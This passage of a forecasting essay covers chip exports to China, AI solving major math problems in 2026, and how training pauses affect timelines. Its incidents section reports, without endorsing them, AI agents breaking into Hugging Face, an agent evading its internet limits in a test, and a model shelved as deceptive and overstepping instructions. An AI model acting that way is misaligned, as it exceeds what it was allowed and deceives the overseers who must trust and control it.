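| Exports of B30As and similar chips, aggressive | 1.6 | 0.9 |

If supply is elastic, factories make extra chips for China, whereas if it is inelastic, every chip for China is one fewer for someone else. The first row is a single scenario because China gets no American chips, so the elasticity of supply doesn't matter. In the final scenario, China is ahead by a factor of 1.1.

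IFP gives no probabilities, but readers can use its table to check each result, see which assumptions matter, and weight the scenarios themselves. The ratio under a perfect ban is 31 because American companies design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, three quarters of which stay in the United States, while China makes the equivalent of 167,000. Smuggling cuts the American advantage by almost two thirds, while the elasticity of supply changes it by less than a factor of two in every row. IFP later argued that chipmaking capacity was so oversubscribed in 2026 that H200s for China would almost certainly displace chips for American customers, which is a reason to favour the right-hand column.

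You can't get a probability, a mean or an interval from the table, even by counting scenarios. Six of the nine involve B30A exports, so treating them as equally likely implies a two-thirds chance that Washington would approve the chip. IFP never suggested that figure, which comes only from its decision to divide exports into more cases than bans. Blackwell chips were still under export controls in November 2026.

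Even with weights, a forecaster should average the chip counts before calculating a ratio, or else publish the ratio for each scenario. Averaging the ratios would be a mistake, because a scenario in which Chinese companies acquire very few chips dominates the result. Suppose that the perfect ban, with a ratio of 31, and baseline exports with inelastic supply, with a ratio of 1.7, are equally likely. The average of the ratios is about 16. But across the two scenarios, American companies acquire the equivalent of 4.4 million B300s on average and Chinese companies 1.1 million, so the ratio of expected computing power is only 4.

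Grunewald's weights can fill part of the gap, since IFP's arithmetic works for H200s as well. By IFP's figures a B300 is worth about 3.8 H100s, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. With smuggling and inelastic supply, the American advantage is then

| H200s imported | American advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 |
| 890,000 | 7.1 |
| 2.3 million | 4.3 |

Combining the two gives a 70% chance of an advantage of about sevenfold, with every other outcome between fourfold and elevenfold. This forecast has a much narrower range than IFP's and is more useful, but it holds only if Blackwell chips stay under controls and smuggling continues at the rate IFP assumed.

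### When one route closes

Smuggling would be unlikely to stay constant, though. AsiaOne's story on the Hong Kong stockpile reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. High prices attract smugglers, so fewer legal imports should mean more illegal ones.

A simple way to model smuggling's response to legal supply is to assume that it rises by a fraction r of the gap between legal imports and the cap. With an illustrative r of 0.3, a shortfall of 790,000 legal H200s reduces China's total imports by only 553,000. The standard deviation of total imports also falls by 30%, from 424,000 to 297,000. A forecaster who simulated legal and illegal imports independently would instead find the total more uncertain than legal imports alone.

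The current level of smuggling is also uncertain. IFP assumed that China would smuggle 4% of American production in 2026, the same share as in 2024. Production had grown about sevenfold in between, so 4% is equivalent to about a million H100s, more than the legal cap on H200s. Grunewald expected around 60% of China's new computing power to come from legal H200s and 25% from chips that Huawei makes in China. The remaining 15%, equivalent to about 210,000 H100s, covered both smuggled chips and chips that Huawei obtains illegally from foreign factories. The two estimates of smuggling therefore differ by at least a factor of five, and the gap is as large as the difference between banning H200 sales and allowing them up to the cap.

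Chinese companies could also get around a ban by renting chips abroad, but the November rule blocks much of this. Data centres that already provide them with computing power above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. "No H200 imports" therefore means something different now than it did in October. It's better to define scenarios by combinations, such as "imports blocked, rental open" and "imports blocked, rental blocked", and to give each combination its own weight. Multiplying separate probabilities would be wrong because the same officials in Washington make both decisions, often for the same reasons.

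Chinese chip production responds more slowly. IFP expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to 55,000 B300s. More demand can't raise that number quickly but might over several years, and Beijing presumably refuses American chips partly to guarantee buyers for Chinese ones. A scenario with few imports in 2026 should therefore include somewhat more Chinese production later in the decade.

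Companies can also switch to weaker chips that need no licence. In October, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. Their total list price is more than $35 billion, over ten times Nvidia's reported sales of licensed H200s. The orders may not all be delivered, and these cards are much less powerful, but a forecast that counts only H200s leaves out most of the dollar value.

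### Two governments and repeated reversals

Since 2025, chip policy has changed much more often than once a year, but a mixture of policy scenarios for a calendar year assumes that one scenario holds from January to December.

| From | Best Nvidia chip that Washington allowed | Beijing's position | Volume sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | Open | Yes |
| October 2023 | H20 | Open | Yes |
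| April 2025 | None comparable | Open | No |
| July 2025 | H20, with a licence | Increasingly opposed | Resuming |
| By October 2025 | H20, with a licence | Purchases banned | No |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | Large imports blocked | No |
| Summer 2026 | H200, with a licence | Small quotas | Limited |
| November 2026 | H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | Large imports blocked | No |

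In the 19 months after April 2025, sales opened or closed four times, or about once every five months. If that rate held, the chance of a year without a change would be about 8%. Four events are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lowest rate in the 95% interval gives only a 50% chance. The best single model may be a regime-switching one, in which sales are either open or closed.

Switching fills in the gap between the lumps. If sales are open for four months of the year, and chips arrive at the monthly rate that would just reach the cap over a full year, China imports about 300,000. Grunewald's mixture gave very little probability to results in that region. (Buyers who expect sales to close will hurry, so a short opening may bring in more chips than its length suggests.)

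*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, ETO's account of the Chinese debate about the H200, describes the worry that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time. Many participants concluded that imported chips were useful but that China shouldn't depend on them. If that account is right, each American reversal makes Beijing less likely to approve imports the next time Washington allows exports, so a forecaster can't estimate the two governments' decisions separately.

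In 2025 IFP argued that China's refusals would probably be short-lived or reduced in scope, because Huawei couldn't meet the demand. The small quotas of 2026 fit the prediction of reduced scope, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing was willing to accept a shortage for longer than IFP expected.

A constant switching rate is still too simple. Washington's decision on the H200 followed a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, and forecasters usually know the dates of summits in advance. Other triggers can't be anticipated. Forecasters can raise the probability of a change around scheduled talks, and should leave some probability for a change in any other month.

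### From fewer chips to weaker models

Most people who ask about export controls want to know how good Chinese AI will be, and the number of chips answers that question poorly. In October 2025 IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold. Suppose that a country's best model depended only on its total computing power, and that computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's quarterly additions. China's lag would then be

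ln 5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years

The measured lag is far shorter. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was two to three months behind Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind it in January and April 2026, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses a different index and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

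These changes don't follow the supply of chips in any obvious way. The lag shrank between April and July 2026, when the first licensed H200s had only begun to arrive.

One reason may be that training the best models takes a small part of a country's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates that both put China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate includes a training cluster of only 128,000, less than 5% of that total. Chinese developers can also copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. A chip shortage might therefore show up first as slower service, fewer users and fewer experiments.

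The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on an assumption about how much capacity companies use. The demand-side analysis finds a minimum of 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that companies use only 20% of their total capacity. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is correct to within a factor of ten.

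Starting from 2.8 million, China would have a total of 2.9 million after importing 100,000 H200s, instead of 3.69 million after importing 890,000, ignoring all other additions. By a rough estimate, that difference would set China back about three months if capability depended entirely on total computing power. If computing power mattered only about a quarter as much, as a lag of five months instead of 21 suggests, the setback would be under a month. Either setback would be hard to detect in the ECI, where errors of a few points are normal and a point corresponds to almost a month of progress.

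How the chips are allocated could greatly change this estimate. According to the July report, Beijing wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running models. If they did, 100,000 H200s would nearly double the training cluster in ChinaTalk's estimate, while adding less than 4% to China's total. A small quota could then give Chinese developers much of the benefit of the full 890,000.

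None of this shows that the controls have had little effect. Chinese technology companies repeatedly name the shortage of chips as their biggest constraint, as IFP notes, and nobody can observe how good their models would be without it. They might be ahead. For a forecast, it's safest to model the number of chips and their effect on capability separately, using a weighted mixture for the first and a wide distribution for how much each missing chip reduces capability, including values near zero. The effect should also be delayed, appearing as a slightly lower growth rate for Chinese models from 2027, because a server that fails to arrive in November doesn't affect models that companies have already trained.

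## Mathematics in 2026: a break that surveys and forecasting panels missed

For years, most people who answered surveys or sat on forecasting panels expected that an AI would take decades to solve one of the great open problems of mathematics. An AI solved one in 2026, and there were so many other results that the count of solved problems went far outside its historical range. Unlike a chip ban, this break has no single date or cause. A steady rise in ability could explain much of it, so it isn't clear that mathematics had a shock.

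### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted the solutions to the top 100. In the six months to early December 2026 there were 32, during a wave of results by AI alone or by people with heavy help from it. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than 32 in total.

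The older numbers are about what one would expect. For conjectures listed on Wikipedia, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them are still open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, 100 open problems yield about 0.7 solutions a year. If 32% fall in half a year, the half-life h satisfies

0.68 = 2^(−0.5/h)

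which makes it about eleven months.

The break came through a series of results over just more than a year. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists it among problems that had stumped people for decades. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. OpenAI followed in September with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and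 is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper concerned the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and the paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

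The results are similar for another list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance based on language models' pairwise comparisons. The October release alone covered 90 of the 500. However, neither list ranks problems by difficulty, which is what matters for explaining the timing.

The results also don't come from one narrow skill. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case, whereas an AI that was good only at searching might be expected to find mostly counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

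### What forecasters had said

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about milestones like these. According to VentureBeat, respondents to its 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem "such as a Millennium Prize problem". In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd. The results came out in September 2026, the same month as the Navier–Stokes solution.

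LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked in 2025 for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The median expert said 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the lower quartile of the forecasts at 30% and the upper at 81%. Aigazine gives a probability of 20% for 2030.

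*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), from the forecasting site Metaculus, has the strictest wording. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a lower quartile before 2030 and an upper quartile in August 2045. The journal requirement alone could delay resolution by years, so this forecast should be somewhat later than the others even if forecasters agree about AI progress.

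| Forecast | Made in | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Long-standing problem solved | about 2050 |
| AI Impacts, over 1,000 researchers | December 2024 | Long-standing problem solved | about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | Solved, or solved with substantial AI help | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | Solved | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | June 2026 | Solved independently and published | December 2035 |

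Forecasters also underestimated progress on problems with known answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics questions whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Aigazine reports a LEAP figure of 23% for FrontierMath being solved by 2030, but it is unclear from the wording whether this is a share of the experts or the probability they assigned.

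Forecasts for the near future could still be accurate. In late 2024, 73 people answered clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline at the end of June 2025. Their median forecast was 1%, and no AI solved one by the deadline. A forecaster who expected nothing to change was right for a year and a half and then badly wrong.

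### Survey medians jump too

These opinions have changed quickly before. AI Impacts surveyed about 700 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 fourteen months later, in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts found that the expected date of human-level performance moved earlier by one to five decades, depending on how the question defined it, and that predictions for 21 of 32 specific tasks also moved earlier.

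Some of this change may come from the sample, because the 2022 survey drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six publication venues. Changes to the questions can't explain much of it, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical.

The large revision is a reason for caution about the earlier forecast. A forecaster who expects next year's releases to bring a date forward should bring it forward now. The direction of revisions should therefore be unpredictable, and large revisions should be rare unless the original forecast was very uncertain. A median that moves by decades after one year of releases shouldn't be treated as accurate to within a few years.

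The estimate for Millennium problems barely changed between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and if anything moved later. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models three months before the 2024 survey, but researchers apparently didn't expect famous problems to be solved sooner because of them. However, the two samples differ, and a few years is a small change for a question like this.

The 2023 survey respondents also gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, slightly before their date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since people hadn't solved these problems either. But they suggest that respondents thought the problems were nearly out of reach and didn't consider how much progress thousands of tireless, capable mathematicians would make on them.

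### How steady progress produces a sudden count

Suppose that every open problem has a difficulty on the same scale as AI ability, and that an AI solves every problem below its own level. If the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, an AI of ability C solves

100 × Φ((C − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. Take m = 170 and s = 5, and let ability rise in equal steps:

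| Ability | Problems solved so far | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0 | – |
| 160 | 2 | 2 |
| 165 | 16 | 14 |
| 170 | 50 | 34 |
| 175 | 84 | 34 |
| 180 | 98 | 14 |

At 15 points a year, roughly the ECI's recent growth rate, the rows are four months apart, so the count rises from 2 to 50 in eight months while ability rises linearly. Each extra point of ability adds about 90 times as many solved problems at the centre of the bell curve as it does three standard deviations below it (the ratio is e^(z²/2), with z = 3). A ninetyfold rise in the yearly count therefore doesn't require AI progress to accelerate.

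The count must eventually fall even if AI keeps improving, because the list of problems will run out. A forecaster who fitted a jump process to the number of solved problems would miss this, so it's better to forecast ability and then convert it into a count.

The real numbers can be made to fit. The ECI record rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November. If 32 problems were within reach at 174 and s is 5, the mean difficulty is about 176, and at 162.5 almost none would have been solvable. With s = 10 the mean is about 179, and about 5 would have been solvable in June. This is no test of the theory, since the forecaster can choose both m and s to match. The next half-year will be more informative. With another 7.5 points, the narrow curve predicts 53 more solutions and the wide one 29. (Both are probably too high, because a list that includes problems as hard as P versus NP is likely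 to have a longer upper tail than a bell curve.)

Someone also has to try the problems. OpenAI posed about 4,000 to its model and published 372 results together. Publishing them together made the count rise more abruptly than the underlying progress, as infrequent model releases also do. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, though the zeta function result evidently took far more. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole batch cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, which a large company could decide to spend at any time.

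To separate ability from effort, a forecaster needs to know how many problems the AI failed to solve. The October success rate was about 9%. In August, a writer at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's rate on the conjectures it tried was at most 1% to 5%. The higher October rate may not reflect progress, because the two sets of problems were different and the August figure was a guess. Leech and colleagues also mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45%, so the choice of problems matters a great deal.

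### Threshold or acceleration

The threshold account and a true acceleration are compatible, and the evidence suggests some of each. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's mathematics index, which applies the ECI's formula to individual questions from FrontierMath, a mock Olympiad-qualifying exam and other tests, instead of to whole benchmarks. The index estimates ability separately from difficulty, so a cluster of equally difficult questions shouldn't make steady progress look like a leap. Progress on the index still sped up with reasoning models, as it did on the ECI.

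Mathematical ability did begin to improve faster, but about two years before the wave of solved problems. On the two lines that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI, reasoning models reach 165 points in September 2026, while the older kind of model would have reached it in early 2030. If 165 is roughly the score at which models begin to solve many famous problems, as in the invented example, the faster progress from 2024 brought the wave forward by more than three years, and the threshold made it abrupt.

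It is harder to say whether ability sped up again in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI published its comparison in April, before the unit distance result. FrontierMath is now of little use for this because, at 94%, few questions remain to separate a good model from a better one. The public ECI rose 11.5 points from June to November, when the trend implied about 6, which is some evidence of a second acceleration. But companies produced several of the biggest results with internal models that have no public ECI, and outsiders can't tell how far ahead of the released models those were.

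The order in which AI solved problems moderately supports the threshold account. Epoch AI also keeps a set of 50 unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath* page explains that the mathematicians who contribute them estimate how many people have seriously tried each one and how long the best-placed expert would need for a 50% chance of success. By August 2026 AI had solved 3 of the 50, and Understanding AI noted that these tended to be the less interesting ones, as we would expect from the lower tail of a difficulty distribution. Solving 3 of 50 puts AI's ability about 1.6 standard deviations below the difficulty of the average problem. If ability grows by 15 points a year, AI would solve half of the set by about February 2027 with s = 5, and by about August 2027 with s = 10.

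The two results on the zeta function fit less well. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the October theorem an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had envisioned no step between a tiny improvement and the full hypothesis, yet AI took 45 days to go from one to the other. Human estimates of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to what AI will solve next, especially for the hardest problems.

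### Why so many forecasters missed in the same direction

A thousand respondents seem like a lot of evidence, but only if they make different mistakes. If each person's error has a standard deviation σ and any two people's errors have a correlation ρ, the error of the average of n people has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose σ is 10 years. If errors were independent, the average of 1,000 people's forecasts would have a standard error of about four months. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the standard error would be about 7 years, and adding another million people would barely reduce it. A high correlation is plausible because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models.

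One mistake forecasters share is expecting scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year. Todd partly blames this for the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast. The natural unit is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rises linearly with ability in the ECI's formula. If the log-odds grow by 2 a year, a score of 2% becomes 13% after one year, 53% after two and 89% after three. Someone who extrapolated the first year's 11-point gain would predict 24% and 35% for the second and third years.

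This explains only part of Todd's error on FrontierMath. The forecast already followed an S-curve, rising from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% at the end of 2030, or about 1 a year in log-odds. The actual rate between the end of 2025 and September 2026 was about 4 a year. Todd also underestimated the speed, partly because of uncertainty about the post-2024 trend.

Anchoring on current performance probably mattered too. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the score AI reached four months after Todd joined the panel. Forecasters tend to start from what the latest model can do and adjust upwards, but they adjust too little when performance is improving fast. In February 2026, a test called First Proof gave AI systems a week to solve ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, interpreted the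 results as showing that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Yet AI had solved up to eight of the ten problems, at least partially. A forecaster who considered these problems to be at the easier end of research mathematics would have expected AI to solve harder ones soon.

It was also reasonable to expect a delay, because Olympiad and FrontierMath questions have known answers, whereas an open problem may need an idea that nobody has had. Todd expected a larger gap between the two for this reason, and Quanta Magazine made the same distinction in April 2026. The gap was about ten months, from the Olympiad to the unit distance result, and the 2025 benchmark scores could not have established that it would be so short.

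The easiest mistake for a modeller to correct is giving too little probability to early dates. A median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026 if the hazard rate is constant, but only 0.3% if the forecast is a bell curve centred on 2054 with a standard deviation of 10 years. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents gave only three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning these into a full curve means fitting a distribution to each response and then combining the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. The early tail, which mattered most here, can depend heavily on the analyst's choice of curve.

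LEAP's experts did better on this count. Their median forecast of 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is spread evenly over 15 years, and the upper quartile of 81% works out to about 10%. When an event with a 6% chance happens, that doesn't prove the forecast was badly calibrated. The forecasts for FrontierMath, programming benchmarks and time horizons were also too low, which strengthens the case for bad calibration, but by less than four independent misses would, because a single wrong belief about the growth rate could have caused them all.

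### Closer forecasts, and forecasts that were too fast

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted this kind of progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right. LEAP members who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and expected to do so within a year or a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The statement was wrong about which company would solve the problem first, but its predicted date was only a few months too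 early.

One year's results don't show that company leaders are the best forecasters, because people who always predict fast progress look good after a fast year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true on time. The misses included AI writing 90% of code by 2025 and AI agents joining the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of anyone's general accuracy. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months, and forecasts with that error would still have been more accurate than most panels'.

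Most of the forecasts that overestimated the pace of change were about AI's effects on the economy. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, looked too high by October, though expected revenue was still inside the stated interval. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, made the opposite error. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

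Solved problems in mathematics have not changed that yet. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas in them. A forecast of economic growth should therefore include the break in mathematics with a long and uncertain delay, and should not base the size of its effect mainly on the number of problems solved.

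## Incidents and pauses: shocks that could slow development

Apart from chip export controls, all the breaks in the trend so far have sped up AI progress. In 2026, AI agents were also involved in serious accidents, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models. These pauses had little effect on the measured trend, but a longer pause could have a large effect, so forecasts need a way to include that risk.

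### What the incidents of 2026 delayed

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI responded by halting some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). On 7 August, the company said that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities and that it was slowing the model down (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. Astra was out by 11 September, so the slowdown announced in August delayed it by at most five weeks.

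On 20 September, another agent got around the limits on its internet access during a test. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the resulting suspension of training lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one, so it had to repeat some work and probably lost more than 11 days.

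OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions. On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor.

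| Event in 2026 | Delay to a model |
|---|---|
| Slowdown of Astra, August | At most 5 weeks after the announcement |
| Second training pause, September | 11 days, plus repeated work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | 17 to 47 days until its successor |
| Talk of a joint pause, September | None visible |
| California's lawsuit, November | None so far |
| Bills in Congress | None so far |

At 15 ECI points a year, 11 days of progress is about half a point, and 17 to 47 days is 0.7 to 1.9 points. Even 1.9 points is about the size of the error in a single score. The delay didn't hold back the world record, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 put above trend in November. Forecasters should have allowed for the delay when predicting OpenAI's next model, but they had little reason to when predicting the best model from any company.

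The last three events in the table have changed only the debate. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause, but agreement could be difficult. California alleges in its suit that the July attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

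Such events can still raise the chance of a later pause, though sometimes with a long lag. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it this month, those measures couldn't delay a model before mid-2028.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many published forecasts leave pauses out on purpose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe their dates as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The November update by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" but urges companies to pause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research before 2028 if regulation and other constraints mostly don't get in the way, but it also calls interruptions "quite likely".

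Conditioning a forecast on no pause is a reasonable way to separate a technical question from a political one. Readers make a mistake when they drop the condition or try to remove it by multiplying the forecast by the chance of no pause.

Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. With no interference, a milestone arrives by some deadline in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones, or 50% overall. Faster progress also causes more accidents, so a pause happens in 50% of the fast futures and only 10% of the slow ones. Any pause pushes the milestone past the deadline. The chance of no pause is 70%, and 50% × 70% is 35%. But the correct answer is

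0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 29%

The shortcut fails because slow futures are overrepresented among those without a pause. The milestone's probability is 41% in the futures where nobody happens to slow down, but 50% if nobody were able to slow down. "As fast as is technically feasible" clearly means the second condition, while "assuming no slowdown" could mean either.

The condition also needs a threshold. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, and it isn't obvious whether 11 days counts as a "substantial" slowdown. A forecaster who decides this afterwards can excuse almost any missed date. A condition such as "no leading company stops frontier training for more than 90 days" would be much easier to judge.

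### Multiplying the chances of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, took the opposite approach and gave each kind of interruption its own probability. They wanted the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and broke this into ten steps. Five of the steps are derailments that the world has to avoid:

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 |
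|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five, multiplied | 38% | 72% |

The figure for war comes from a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would push the milestone past the deadline. Most of the 40% reflects a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips were made. The figure for pandemics is the product of a 95% chance of avoiding a natural derailment and a 95% chance of avoiding an engineered one. The figure for depressions is based on one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years, which gives 10% over two decades, and on the assumption that half of those would cause enough delay to miss the deadline. The 70% for regulation reflects a judgement that governments would act once people felt their jobs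 were unsafe. "Delay caused by AI itself" includes the possibility that an advanced AI warns people to slow down.

Multiplying doesn't require the events to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs are. They cite Nate Silver as a forecaster who failed to do this in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six successive coin flips. However, it's hard to be sure that anyone has made the adjustment. The depression figure, for example, starts from a historical base rate, but wars and pandemics can cause depressions, so a world that has avoided both should have a somewhat lower rate.

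The chance of avoiding every derailment depends on how much the derailments overlap. If they all fall in the same futures, it is 70%, the lowest of the chances of avoiding each one individually. If no future contains more than one, it is only 15%. This range hardly affects the paper's conclusion, because the other five steps already multiply to 1.1%, and the final answer stays between 0.2% and 0.7% (the paper gives 0.4%). But for a forecaster who thinks the milestone would otherwise have a 60% chance, the answer could be anywhere from 9% to 42%.

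A derailment in this framework only has to last past 2043, so the chance of avoiding all five derailments rises to 72% for 2100, even though a war or a pandemic could start in the 57 additional years. Most of the 62% chance of derailment by 2043 is therefore a chance of delay, and a forecaster who wants a distribution over dates also needs to know how long the delays last.

These numbers can't be applied directly to a nearer deadline either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect the milestone within five or ten years to reduce them substantially. A 62% chance of derailment, spread evenly over twenty years, is a hazard of about 4.9% a year, or 9% over two years. But the 62% covers only events serious enough to delay the milestone past 2043. A much smaller interruption, such as a six-month pause, could make a forecast for 2028 wrong.

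### Which comes first, the milestone or the pause

A forecast with hazard rates can handle any deadline. Let λ be the yearly hazard of the milestone while work continues, and θ the hazard of a pause. If both are constant and independent, then

P(milestone comes first, within t years) = λ/(λ + θ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + θ)t))

The second factor is the chance that the milestone or a pause happens in time, and the first is the share of those cases in which the milestone comes first. With λ = 0.7 and θ = 0.2, the chance of reaching the milestone within a year, before any pause, is 0.78 × 0.59, or 46%. The chance that a pause comes first is 13%, and the chance that neither happens is 41%. Without the risk of a pause, the chance of reaching the milestone would be 50%.

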